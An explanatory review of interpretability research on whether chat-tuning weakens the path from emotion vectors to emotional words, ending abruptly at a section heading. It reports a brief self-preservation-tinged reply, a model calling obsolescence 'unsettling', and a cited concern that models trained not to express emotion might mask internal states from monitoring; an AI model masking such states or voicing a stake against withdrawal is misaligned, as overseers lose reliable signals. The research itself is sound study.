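# Does Post-Training Weaken the Path from Emotion Representations to Emotional Words in Chat Models?

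## What it would mean for training to weaken the path from emotion to words

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it in two main stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example replies (instruction tuning), pairs of better and worse replies (preference optimisation) or rewards for good results (reinforcement learning). The result is a chat-tuned model, which many papers call an "instruct" model.

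Many chat-tuned models answer in an even, professional tone, including on subjects that most people would write about with more emotion. This is a little odd, because the models learned from human writing, and a network can better predict what an angry customer or a guilty character will write next if it keeps track of the anger or guilt. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found such emotion-tracking patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat-tuned model from Anthropic. One explanation for the even tone is that post-training leaves these patterns in place but weakens their effect on the words the model writes.

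Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the same research, proposes monitoring emotion patterns for early signs of bad behaviour. It also warns that training a model not to express emotion may leave the patterns intact and teach the model to mask them. A calm reply would then be poor evidence of which patterns are active inside the model. No study yet appears to have traced the signal from pattern to written word in both a base model and its chat-tuned version, so the available evidence covers only individual steps.

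None of this settles whether a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues state that their findings do not imply subjective experience. The "sad" pattern represents the concept of sadness, and it activates for a character in a story as readily as for the assistant.

### From internal vector to word score

At each token position, the network carries a vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. After the last layer, the network compares the vector with each row of the output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a raw score for that token, called a logit. A final step converts the logits into probabilities.

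Each comparison is a dot product, so the score can be split into parts. In the decomposition given by *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), which ignores a rescaling step called layer normalisation, a token's logit is the sum of the dot products between its output row and what the input and each layer added to the stream. One can therefore estimate how much of the score for "heartbreaking" came from a particular layer, or from a particular direction in the stream.

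The choice of word depends only on differences between logits. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out that the difference between two words' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities. Adding 1 to one word's logit multiplies its odds against any unchanged word by about 2.7, and adding 3 multiplies them by about 20.

### How researchers extract an emotion vector

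An emotion vector is a direction in the residual stream that represents one emotion concept. Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write one-paragraph stories for each of 171 emotion words, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics (a tenant receives an eviction notice, a neighbour wants to install a fence), or a little over 205,000 stories in total. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensation, speech and setting. If a vector promotes the word "desperate", this is therefore probably not because the stories were full of that word.

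The researchers then recorded the residual stream as the model processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged over all its stories, using only tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They subtracted the mean across emotions from each average to remove what the stories had in common. To reduce confounds, they also ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the main directions along which activity varied (enough to cover half the variance), and projected those directions out of the emotion vectors. This reduced token-to-token noise, though the qualitative findings held without it. Most of their measurements come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

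Other groups use very similar methods. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) also computes a mean for each emotion and subtracts the global mean. Adding the resulting vectors to the stream produced the intended emotion in 91.22% of held-out test cases.

A fair comparison of a base model with its chat-tuned version needs emotion vectors extracted by the same method, at a comparable layer in both. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, extracted vectors for 20 emotions from small open models and found them much less distinct than in Sonnet 4.5, where opposites point away from each other. In the small models, even happy and sad pointed in partly similar directions. Some of this difference may arise because Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text, which leaves in every vector whatever emotional passages have in common. Subtracting the mean across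 emotions removes that shared part. The layer also matters. In one 24-layer model, the average similarity between emotion vectors was 0.357 at the middle layer and 0.960 a quarter of the way up, where the vectors were almost interchangeable.

### Activation, gain and gating

Activation is how strongly an emotion vector is present in the residual stream at a given token and layer. Researchers usually measure it as the projection of the stream onto the vector, or as a cosine similarity, which also divides out the stream's overall length. Gain is how much the logit of an emotional word changes per unit of activation. With *a* for activation and *g* for gain:

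contribution to the word's logit ≈ *a* × *g*

*g* = direct effect through the output matrix + indirect effects through later layers

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses the same two-factor form for the influence of one network component on another, multiplying a sensitivity (a partial derivative) by the strength of the source's activation. It blocks indirect routes to isolate direct effects, but here the gain should include both direct and indirect routes because both change the output word.

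One can easily read the direct effect by multiplying the emotion vector by the output matrix and looking at which tokens score highest. This is a use of the logit lens, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as decoding intermediate states with the model's own final output matrix. Indirect effects are harder to measure because later layers read the emotion vector too, and what they write in response can add to its direct effect or cancel it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that the logit lens cannot measure these effects, and that finding them requires intervening on the running model. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) says that projecting a component straight to the vocabulary gives an "illusory" interpretation if the component works mainly through later components.

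A toy model in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) shows how far the direct effect and the total gain can differ. Its output *y* is the sum of a direct signal *x* and a correction from a later stage that always equals −*x*, so changing *x* does nothing to *y* even though the direct signal is fully intact. Similarly, an emotion vector could have a direct effect of 1.5 on the word "heartbreaking" and cause a response of −1.2 from later layers, leaving a total gain of only 0.3. Applying the logit lens to the vector would still return a list of sad words.

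Gating is the hypothesis that post-training lowers the gain while leaving the activation about the same. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises a somewhat similar earlier finding by Lee and colleagues about toxic language. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. DPO left the vectors that promote toxic language in place, and the model learned distributed offsets that bypass them.

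Gain is a local slope, so it can differ between prompts and layers and may not hold for large pushes. It also cannot be measured from finished text. When Jeong pushed the small model GPT-2 from aggressive towards calm writing, an outside classifier's anger score for the text fell from 0.945 to 0.041 as the push increased from 0.01 to 0.02 of the stream's length. Jeong had the model pick its top-scoring token at each step, so a small change in logits could swap one word and change the rest of the passage.

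Gating also has to be specific to emotion, so a test for it needs unemotional concepts as a control. Post-training changes how confident models are in general, and if all of a model's logits shrank together, its gain would fall for "carburettor" as well as "heartbreaking". Du and colleagues looked to "entropy neurons", which scale the logits without reordering them, to explain this change in confidence. They found largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, so they could not explain the change that way, and its cause remains unknown.

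### Other explanations for sober text

The simplest alternative explanation is that emotion vectors activate less after post-training. Post-training may change which situations activate them, so the model could use fewer emotional words even if the gain from activation to words stayed the same. Anthropic reports such shifts in Sonnet 4.5, with activation rising for some emotions and falling for others.

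Post-training might also rotate the direction. The chat-tuned model may represent sadness along a somewhat different direction, in which case a probe (a fixed vector used to read activation) built on the base model would miss part of it. This seems to depend on the concept. Du and colleagues extracted directions from Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training, and found that the old direction worked as well as the new one for truthfulness but failed for refusal. Removing the chat-tuned model's own refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%. We therefore can't assume that emotion behaves like truthfulness. Sofroniew and colleagues assumed that emotion vectors keep their meaning across post-training, and they regard their results as supporting that assumption.

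Post-training may also have made sober words more likely. If it raises the logits of "difficult" and "understandable" whenever a user brings bad news, "heartbreaking" becomes less likely even if the path from the emotion representation to it is unchanged. A fixed penalty on emotional words would have the same effect. Unlike gating, both lower an emotional word's baseline logit relative to sober words without changing how much that logit rises as the emotion representation gets stronger.

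Finally, there may be no suppression to explain. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), a study of distress-like replies, compared base and chat-tuned models in three families and found that post-training amplified distress in Google's Gemma. Post-training can also appear to suppress emotion when a measurement captures the user's emotion rather than the assistant's. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one a good reply would carry. Activations at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with those just before the reply. A strong "afraid" activation on a frightened user's message, followed by a calm answer, may only mean that the model represents two speakers in different states. Activation just before the reply is the better measure, since it correlated at 0.87 with activation during the reply.

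### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. A user writes that their dog died this morning, and the model's reply has reached "This is". The candidates for the next word are "heartbreaking" and "difficult". In the base model the "sad" vector has activation 2 and gain 1.5 on "heartbreaking", so it adds 3.0 to that word's logit and multiplies its odds against "difficult" by 20. Now take three chat-tuned models:

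- Under gating, activation is 1.9 and gain 0.3, which adds 0.57.
- With weaker activation, activation is 0.38 and gain 1.5, which also adds 0.57.
- With competing words, the path still adds 3.0, but post-training has raised "difficult" by 2.43, leaving a relative advantage of 0.57.

In all three chat-tuned models, the odds of "heartbreaking" over "difficult" rise by a factor of 1.8, compared with 20 in the base model. If "difficult" would be four times as likely as "heartbreaking" without this increase, the base model picks "heartbreaking" in about 83% of the cases where it uses one of the two words, and each chat-tuned model picks it in about 31%. Collecting more replies to this prompt would not help distinguish the three chat-tuned models, because the differences between them do not show in the text alone.

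Internal measurements can tell the three cases apart. A probe reads 1.9 under gating, 2 with competing words and 0.38 with weaker activation. Steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream during a run, distinguishes gating from the other two. One extra unit of the "sad" vector adds 0.3 to the logit of "heartbreaking" in the gated model and 1.5 in the others. Both tests are needed because a probe can pick up a signal that the network never uses. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes in general detect correlation, and that only an intervention can show that a representation has any effect.

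Rotation can spoil both tests. Suppose the chat-tuned model still has activation 2 and gain 1.5, but along a new direction whose cosine similarity with the old one is 0.19. The old probe reads 0.38, just as it would if activation had collapsed. Steering with the old vector adds about 0.29 per unit, almost the same as if the path were gated (assuming the rest of the old vector does nothing). Yet the model's own path still adds the full 3.0, so rotation by itself does not make the text less emotional. It only misleads researchers who measure the chat-tuned model with the base model's vectors, and extracting new vectors from each model avoids this problem.

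### What each account predicts

The table below also includes prefilling, which fixes the opening words of a reply and lets each model continue from there. This helps because a base model has no training in the chat format, so its reply to a chat prompt is hard to compare with an assistant's. *Gemma Needs Help* cut replies at two places, 20 tokens in and at the first emotional expression. The early cut shows whether a model introduces emotion after a neutral start, and the later cut shows whether it continues emotion already expressed.

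All entries describe the chat-tuned model relative to its base model.

| Account | Probe | Logit lens on the emotion vector | Steering | Prefill with an emotional opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gating | About the same activation | Unchanged if later layers do the damping; fewer emotional words if the direct route weakened | The same push moves emotional words less | Continuation stays more sober, unless the gating acts only on the opening words |
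| Weaker activation | Lower activation | Unchanged | The same push works as well as before | Gap narrows if the opening revives the activation |
| Rotated direction | Old probe reads low; a new one reads normally | Old vector gives a poorer word list; a new one gives emotional words | Old vector works poorly; a new one works well | No gap from rotation alone |
| Competing sober words | About the same activation | Unchanged | Same change in the emotional word's logit, from a worse starting point | Gap remains wherever a sober word fits |
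| No suppression | Same or higher activation just before the reply | Unchanged | The same push works as well as before | Continuation is as emotional as the base model's, or more so |

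## What post-training changes in the emotion representations themselves

Gating requires the emotion vectors to stay roughly intact through post-training, with about the same activation as before. The evidence that they stay intact is fairly good. Chat-tuned models arrange emotion concepts much as their base models do, and their activations still separate emotional from neutral text almost perfectly. The evidence on activation is less favourable to gating, because post-training Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the activation of gloomy emotions just before a reply and lowered that of exuberant ones.

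### Which probe to use on which model

The simplest way to compare emotion representations in a base model and its chat-tuned version is to extract one set of emotion vectors and apply it to both models. Both readings then refer to the same direction, so subtracting one from the other gives the change in activation. But if post-training rotates the direction that represents an emotion, the rotation can look like weaker activation.

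Refitting, which means running the same extraction separately on each model, avoids this problem. But a refitted probe finds an emotion's new direction without showing that the direction has rotated, and readings from two different vectors have no common unit. Refitted probes are therefore good for testing whether the representations keep their structure (whether sadness is still closer to grief than to pride) and their information (whether a classifier can still separate sad text from angry text). They are poor at measuring changes in strength, because a classifier would score just as well if post-training halved every emotional signal along with the noise around it.

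Refitting is also sensitive to how the vectors are extracted. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, compared vectors taken while a model read emotional passages with vectors taken while it wrote them. The two methods gave emotion geometries that correlated at only 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. Varying eight settings within the writing method, such as the number of prompts and the token position, lowered the correlation to between 0.02 and 0.03 in both models.

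A third option is a crosscoder, a network that learns one shared dictionary of features from both models' activations on the same text. Each feature has one direction in the base model and another in the chat-tuned model. If a sadness feature has a substantial direction in both, both models represent it, and the angle between the two directions shows how far it has rotated. However, crosscoders aren't trained specifically to find emotion features, so they may split sadness across several features or fail to learn it. The penalty that keeps the number of active features low can also shrink a weak direction to zero, making a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

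An easier way to check for rotation is to take the cosine between the base model's "sad" vector and the post-trained model's. This works because post-training starts from the base model's weights, so the two models share a coordinate system.

### Emotions keep their places relative to one another

In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) refitted vectors for 171 emotions in the base and chat-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 models at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B). All six models processed the same 205,200 stories without chat formatting.

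For each model, Hollowell computed the cosine between every pair of emotion vectors, giving a table of how similar the emotions are to one another. The tables for models that differed only in size or only in tuning agreed at 0.992 to 0.996, where 1 means identical. Resampling the stories within a single model gave agreement of at least 0.9976 in 95% of cases. So base and chat-tuned models differ by more than sampling noise, but only very slightly.

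Hollowell also registered a set of predictions in July 2026, before extracting vectors from five of the six models. Most of the measures had a floor, the smallest change that would count as an effect. The floor was 0.15 for both the correlation between the vectors' main axis of variation and human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and the correlation between the second axis and ratings of arousal (how energised it is). Averaged over the three sizes, tuning raised the valence correlation by 0.056 and lowered the arousal correlation by 0.083. No other measure with a floor changed by more than its floor at the analysis layer, two-thirds of the way through each network.

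Tuning probably does alter the geometry a little, in a consistent direction, even though the changes in correlation were below Hollowell's floor of 0.15. Hollowell based that floor on the noise expected when comparing two independent samples. But the base and chat-tuned correlations use the same 45 rated emotions, so much of that noise cancels out. Hollowell estimates that this made the floor six to fifteen times stricter than one that accounted for the overlap. A later analysis that did account for it gave a 95% interval of 0.030 to 0.091 for the rise in valence correlation and 0.045 to 0.129 for the fall in arousal correlation, both of which exclude zero.

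Preserved geometry also does not show that the vectors stayed in place. If post-training rotated all 171 together, the cosines between them would not change. Hollowell's attempt to predict one model's vectors from another's cannot rule out such a rotation either, because it begins by fitting one. In every same-size pair, emotions left out of the fit mapped closest to their own counterparts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when Hollowell used separate story topics for the two models, simple word counts matched emotions about as well as the fitted maps did.

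Results are similar in other model families. Jeong extracted vectors for 20 emotions and a neutral category from six families of small models, using the same method for base and chat-tuned versions. In five families, the two versions' tables of similarities between emotions correlated at 0.92 or more. In the sixth, Gemma-3 1B, the similarities changed a lot. Jeong suggests that post-training reorganises emotion representations only when pretraining has left them immature.

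That explanation rests on one model, and the measurement there is doubtful for a reason that Jeong also gives. Gemma-3 1B is highly anisotropic, meaning that its activations nearly all point the same way. This makes cosines unreliable, and the base version's table correlated at only about 0.20 with every other model's table, regardless of family. Rescaling the tables linearly does not help because it does not change the correlations. Jeong treats comparisons as unreliable when anisotropy exceeds 0.95. The base version of Gemma-3 1B scores 0.997 and the chat-tuned version 0.982, both above that threshold, so the apparent reorganisation could be largely an artefact.

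### Chat-tuned models still register emotion without emotion words

Similar geometry could just mean that both models have learned which emotion words go together. To test this, Keeman (2026), a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short vignettes for *Whether, Not Which* that convey eight emotions through situation and behaviour alone, without emotion words. In one, a kitchen table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a man's photo and a small urn stand across from a woman's seat. Another 96 texts covered the same topics without emotional content. Keeman trained separate probes on the base and chat-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

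In all six models, the probes separated emotional from neutral texts almost perfectly. Their AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random emotional text above a random neutral one, was at least 0.999. The chat-tuned models reached this level one or two layers earlier than their base models. To check whether the probe was only detecting vividness, Keeman also tested 24 neutral narratives with as much sensory detail as the emotional vignettes. The probe gave these narratives an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes.

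A score at the ceiling can hide a moderate decline, so the harder task of naming which of the eight emotions a vignette conveys is more useful. Scores on it were slightly lower after tuning in all three pairs:

| Model | Measure | Base | Chat-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Eight-way AUROC | 0.954 | 0.933 |
| | Clustering by emotion | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| Llama-3-8B | Eight-way AUROC | 0.988 | 0.981 |
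| | Clustering by emotion | 0.044 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Eight-way AUROC | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| | Clustering by emotion | 0.089 | 0.038 |

The confidence intervals for the eight-way scores overlap within each pair, so the declines may be noise. The clustering rows give silhouette scores, which measure how much closer a text is to texts with the same emotion than to texts with a different one.

Keeman argues that tuning makes emotion information more accessible. The information survives tuning, but there is little sign that it generally becomes easier to use. Clustering scores show that before tuning, texts in Llama-3-8B grouped mainly by whether they contained emotion words, and afterwards mainly by emotion. Gemma-2-9B changed in the opposite direction, and Llama-3.2-1B barely changed. Keeman acknowledges the Gemma result and suggests that the effect depends on the model family. Keeman also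 trained probes on text with emotion words and tested them on the vignettes. The probes did slightly worse in every chat-tuned model than in its base model (0.81 against 0.85 in the smallest pair).

These probes also worked under favourable conditions, because Keeman's prompts asked the model to classify the emotion in each text and gave two worked examples. The results show that information about emotion is available when the model is prompted for it, but the model may not use it in the same way in an ordinary reply.

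*Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) tested whether emotion directions carry over from synthetic sentences to eight human-written datasets, from Reddit comments to German plays. Tuning appeared to help on one measure, the average cosine between the synthetic and human-written versions of an emotion. For English text, this rose from 0.84 to 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.88 to 0.90 in OLMo 2. But probe accuracy on English text fell from 0.47 to 0.40 in Llama, while rising from 0.42 to 0.47 in OLMo. Distances between texts were also severely distorted in about half the layers of the chat-tuned OLMo.

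Most of these figures compare two kinds of text within one model, so they give only indirect evidence of what tuning did. In one direct comparison, Reichman and colleagues looked at how emotions rank along the main axes before and after tuning. According to Hollowell's summary, tuning largely preserved the order.

### Activation before a reply shifts in Sonnet 4.5

The strongest evidence against pure gating comes from the one comparison that measured activation immediately before a reply. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted probes from the post-trained Sonnet 4.5 and applied them to both that model and its base model. Their prompts included neutral questions and emotionally charged messages an AI assistant might receive, such as one from a lonely user who has stopped talking to family, lavish praise, and a question about Anthropic withdrawing the model. They measured activation at the colon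 after "Assistant".

This gives each model a profile of 171 readings, one per emotion. The two profiles correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones, so much of the original pattern survives post-training, but less of it on challenging prompts. The base profile accounts for about 69% (0.83 squared) of the variation in the post-trained profile on neutral prompts and about 45% (0.67 squared) on challenging ones.

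The researchers also subtracted the base profile from the post-trained one to see how each emotion had shifted. The shifts on neutral and challenging prompts correlated at 0.90, though they were somewhat larger on challenging prompts. Post-training seems to have moved the model's emotional starting point in much the same way whatever the user asks, so the difference between its responses to hard and neutral questions may have changed relatively little.

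The table below gives average readings over all prompts, as cosine similarities. The values are small, but so are nearly all the readings in both models.

| Emotion | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 | +0.040 |
| Gloomy | 0.002 | 0.033 | +0.031 |
| Sad | −0.002 | 0.025 | +0.026 |
| Angry | −0.017 | −0.016 | +0.001 |
| Guilty | 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.002 |
| Happy | 0.011 | −0.006 | −0.018 |
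| Exuberant | 0.009 | −0.019 | −0.028 |
| Playful | −0.002 | −0.030 | −0.028 |

Pure gating predicts values close to zero throughout the last column. This holds for anger and guilt. But activation fell for exuberance and playfulness, which would make replies more sober, and rose for sadness and gloom, so we would expect somewhat gloomier replies if the gain had stayed the same.

Some of the post-trained model's replies differed in tone from the base model's. When a user called the model basically perfect, the base model replied that it was flattered but had limitations and flaws. The post-trained model replied that such praise "actually makes me a bit uncomfortable". When asked about Anthropic withdrawing it, the base model said it had no strong sense of self-preservation and would accept the decision. The post-trained model said that if it had something like continuous experience, there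 was "something unsettling about obsolescence". In reply to a lonely user, the base model first said it was honoured by the user's trust, while the post-trained model went straight to its concern about the user's isolation.

In each case, the wording changed along with the internal activation. Sofroniew and colleagues think training may have pushed the assistant away from both sycophantic enthusiasm and defensive hostility, towards a more measured and contemplative stance. That would explain how a model can become less effusive and more openly uneasy at once. However, the examples are single replies to prompts that the researchers chose for their large shifts, so they do not show how often this happens. Gain may also have changed, but this experiment measured only activation.

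If post-training had removed something that all emotional text has in common, these probes would not detect it. The extraction subtracts the mean across emotions, so the 171 vectors roughly cancel when added together, and the readings for any text average close to zero. (The average change across all 171 was only about 0.001.) Weaker distinctions between emotions would show up as readings closer to zero, but the average readings spread further from zero, from between −0.028 and 0.035 in the base model to between −0.044 and nearly 0.050 after post-training.

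Rotation could explain some of that widening by weakening the base model's readings. It explains the changes in sign less convincingly, because partial rotation shrinks a reading but should not by itself turn brooding from negative to positive or happy from positive to negative.

Some evidence also suggests that the vectors mean much the same thing in both models. Sofroniew and colleagues asked each model to choose between pairs of activities, then steered with emotion vectors while the model processed some of the options. Emotion vectors that were more active when the model preferred an activity also tended to increase that preference when used for steering. The correlation between the two effects was 0.87 in the base model and 0.85 in the post-trained model, even though the vectors came from the post-trained model. This result would be unlikely if the vectors had lost their meaning in the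 base model, but it might still occur if their directions differed moderately between the models.

### Gemma 2 shifts in a different way

Hollowell ran a similar comparison on Gemma 2, applying each chat-tuned model's probes to both that model and its base version. Hollowell ran the probes on 500 emotionally neutral dialogues and averaged the readings over each dialogue from the 50th token onward. The base and chat-tuned profiles correlated at 0.997 for the 2B pair and 0.999 for the other two pairs.

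Most of the agreement in these figures, which are much higher than Sonnet's 0.83, has little to do with how the models respond to a particular dialogue. Activations in these models share a large common component, which dominates the cosine with every probe. Hollowell therefore repeated the analysis after centring, which subtracts each model's mean activation and leaves only what varies between dialogues. The correlations became 0.83 for 2B, 0.95 for 27B and −0.12 for 9B.

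The apparent scrambling of emotion signals in the 9B model after tuning came from a few of its 3,584 coordinates. Leaving out the most variable coordinate raised the correlation from −0.12 to 0.77, and leaving out two raised it to 0.92. Centring subtracts each model's own mean, which removes nearly all of the average activation, so a few erratic coordinates can dominate what remains. It would also remove a constant shift like the one in Sonnet. Neither version of the analysis is a clean test of whether emotion activation stayed the same.

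The uncentred readings do allow a comparison of which emotions rose and fell. In the 27B pair, five of the ten emotions that fell most were related to guilt: regretful, remorseful, guilty, sorry and self-critical. Resigned, docile and indifferent were among those that rose most, along with several kinds of anxiety.

Guilt-related emotions were also among those that moved the most in the refitted geometry. Hollowell lined up the two main emotion axes of each base model with those of its chat-tuned version, then measured how far each emotion had moved. At every model size, regretful was among the five of the 171 emotions that moved the most, guilty was in the top six and remorseful was in the top thirteen. Vindictive, vengeful and spiteful moved the most in the 27B pair, but not in the smaller pairs. The full ranking was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between the 2B and 27B pairs.

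This ranking was exploratory, and two follow-up tests did not settle what it means. The first tested whether tuning displaces self-conscious moral emotions in general, including guilt, shame and embarrassment. Hollowell found no detectable effect, but with only seven such emotions, the test could have missed a large one. For the second, Hollowell filed a prediction in advance that tuning would lower five named probes on twelve new scenarios. All five fell, but the combined result for the three main guilt probes was *p* = 0.056. Hollowell had not set a significance threshold beforehand, chose 0.05 after seeing the result, and so counted the prediction as failed.

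The Gemma shifts barely resemble Sonnet's. Across the 171 emotions, they correlated with the Sonnet shifts at −0.24 for the 2B pair, 0.23 for 9B and 0.03 for 27B. Tuning lowered "reflective" in Gemma 27B but raised it in Sonnet, where it was among the three largest increases. "Spiteful" fell further than any other emotion in Sonnet but rose in Gemma 2B. Different methods may explain some of the mismatch, since Hollowell averaged activations over neutral dialogue and Sofroniew and colleagues read them at a single token before a reply. But even within Gemma, the 27B shifts correlated at only about 0.2 with those of the smaller models. A researcher testing for lower gain in a new model would have to measure its activation shifts first, because the Sonnet and Gemma results don't reliably predict which emotions will shift.

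## Reading emotion vectors through the output vocabulary

Emotion vectors could keep their structure through post-training but lose their connection to emotional words. The easiest part of that connection to check is the direct route, by which a vector raises a word's score without relying on later layers. Hollowell's readouts from base and chat-tuned Gemma 2 models show no consistent loss of this route after tuning. However, these readouts rank words without measuring how strong the route is, and they leave out the vector's effects through later layers.

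### How the logit lens works

The logit lens scores every token in the vocabulary against an internal vector, in four steps:

1. Take a vector from some layer. It can be the whole residual stream at one token or an extracted direction such as the "sad" vector.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation, or leave it out.
3. Multiply the result by the output matrix, which gives one score per token.
4. Rank the tokens by score.

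With *h* for the vector and *U* for the output matrix:

scores = *U* · norm(*h*)

Gemma 2 uses a form of normalisation called RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scaling factor:

norm(*h*) = *s* ⊙ *h* / √(mean(*h*²) + ε)

Here *s* is the list of scaling factors, ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

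Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and the vocabulary has three tokens. The "sad" vector is (2, 1), and the scaling factors are 1 and 5.

| Token | Row in output matrix | Score without normalisation | Score with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| grief | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.26 |
| table | (0, 1) | 1 | 3.16 |
| party | (−1, 0) | −2 | −1.26 |

Without normalisation, "grief" ranks first. Normalisation turns the vector into (1.26, 3.16), which puts "table" first. Dividing by the vector's size shrinks all the scores by the same proportion, so the change in order comes entirely from the scaling factor of 5.

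Something similar happens in real models. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) found scaling factors of up to about 82 in the base version of Gemma 2 27B. With normalisation, "guilt" dropped out of the top five tokens for the "guilty" vector, and the list for "sad" filled with word fragments. Hollowell therefore leaves normalisation out when listing a vector's top tokens, arguing that normalisation suits whole residual states, whose other contents limit the effect of the large factors.

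Leaving it out gives more readable lists, but they aren't necessarily better estimates of the direct effect. When the model writes, it applies the same scaling factors to everything in the stream, including the emotion signal. For an emotion vector *v* and a word whose output row is *u*, the direct part of the gain is roughly

direct gain ≈ *u* · (*s* ⊙ *v*) / *r*

where *r* is the root-mean-square size of the whole residual stream at that token. A ranking does not depend on *r*. If post-training doubled *r* and changed nothing else, the direct gain would halve for every word, and the list of top tokens would stay the same.

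The logit lens also leaves out indirect effects. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the model's actual output as *U* · norm(*h* + everything that later layers add). The logit lens uses the same expression but sets the later layers' additions to zero.

In the formula for direct gain, the output matrix and scaling factors are the same for every prompt, so direct gain can differ between fiction and an assistant's reply only if *r* does. Suppression that applies only when the model speaks as an assistant would therefore mostly have to work through weaker activation or later layers.

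### Why early layers are hard to read

Setting the later additions to zero causes the largest errors in early layers, where the most computation remains. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often just the input token.

There are two main reasons for this. First, later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, which the model may rely on as a constant correction. The lens leaves this out, so it systematically favours some tokens over others. In GPT-Neo-2.7B this bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. Second, the same feature may lie along different directions at different depths, while the output matrix suits only the directions used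 at the end.

The standard correction is the tuned lens. For each layer it learns a matrix *A* and an offset *b*, which translate that layer's vectors into the form that the final layer uses:

tuned lens(*h*) = logit lens(*A h* + *b*)

Belrose and colleagues kept the model frozen and trained *A* and *b* to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. These lenses had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. However, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that replacing the logit lens with tuned lenses had little effect on its results in an exploratory check on 100 prompts from a set of yes/no questions.

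A tuned lens trained on a base model can also work on a chat-tuned version of that model. Belrose and colleagues trained one lens on LLaMA 13B and another on Vicuna 13B, a chat-tuned version of LLaMA, then tested both on Vicuna. The two lenses performed about equally well on assistant conversations. On general text, the LLaMA lens was worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte.

A lens trained on the base model is useful for studying suppression, because a lens trained on the chat-tuned model could hide it. The chat-tuned model's lens learns to reproduce that model's final output, so if later layers routinely make "heartbreaking" less likely, *A* and *b* will tend to do the same. The base model's lens instead estimates the output that the base model's later layers would have produced from the same vector. If the two lenses disagree mainly on emotional words, that would suggest post-training changed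 how later layers treat emotion. The good transfer from LLaMA to Vicuna does not rule out such a change, because it is an average over all text, and emotional words make up only a small part of that text.

### The words that Sonnet 4.5's vectors promote

Sofroniew and colleagues applied the logit lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors. The table below gives the top five tokens for each of six emotions, next to Hollowell's lists for the base version of Gemma 2 27B. Many tokens are word fragments, such as "mour", the start of "mourning".

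| Vector | Sonnet 4.5 (chat-tuned) | Gemma 2 27B (base) |
|---|---|---|
| Sad | mour, grief, tears, lonely, crying | loneliness, depression, sadness, Lon, Depression |
| Desperate | desperate, desper, urgent, bankrupt, urg | desperate, desesper, desperation, 優しい, afford |
| Guilty | guilt, conscience, guilty, shame, blamed | guilt, carteles, irée, 졍, etl |
| Calm | leis, relax, thought, enjoyed, amusing | curious, satisfied, mindful, enjoy, entstand |
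| Loving | treas, loved, ♥, treasure, loving | goofy, tenderness, 忽, corações, licate |
| Nervous | nerv, nervous, anx, trem, anxiety | Anxiety, nervousness, nervously, Anxiety, anxiety |

The tokens that Sonnet's vectors lower also fit the emotions. The "desperate" vector lowers "pleased" and "enjoyed", the "calm" vector lowers "desperate" and an expletive, and the "sad" vector lowers "excited" and the exclamation mark.

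These lists show that post-training did not eliminate the direct route in Sonnet 4.5, since the model's "sad" vector still points towards "grief" and "tears". Determining whether the route became weaker would require a comparison with Sonnet's own base model.

Gemma can't substitute for that base model. Its lists are messier than Sonnet's, but the two models come from different developers, and Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens includes words and fragments from many languages. The two models' lists may also come from different calculations, because Sofroniew and colleagues did not specify whether they applied normalisation.

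### Twelve emotions in six Gemma models

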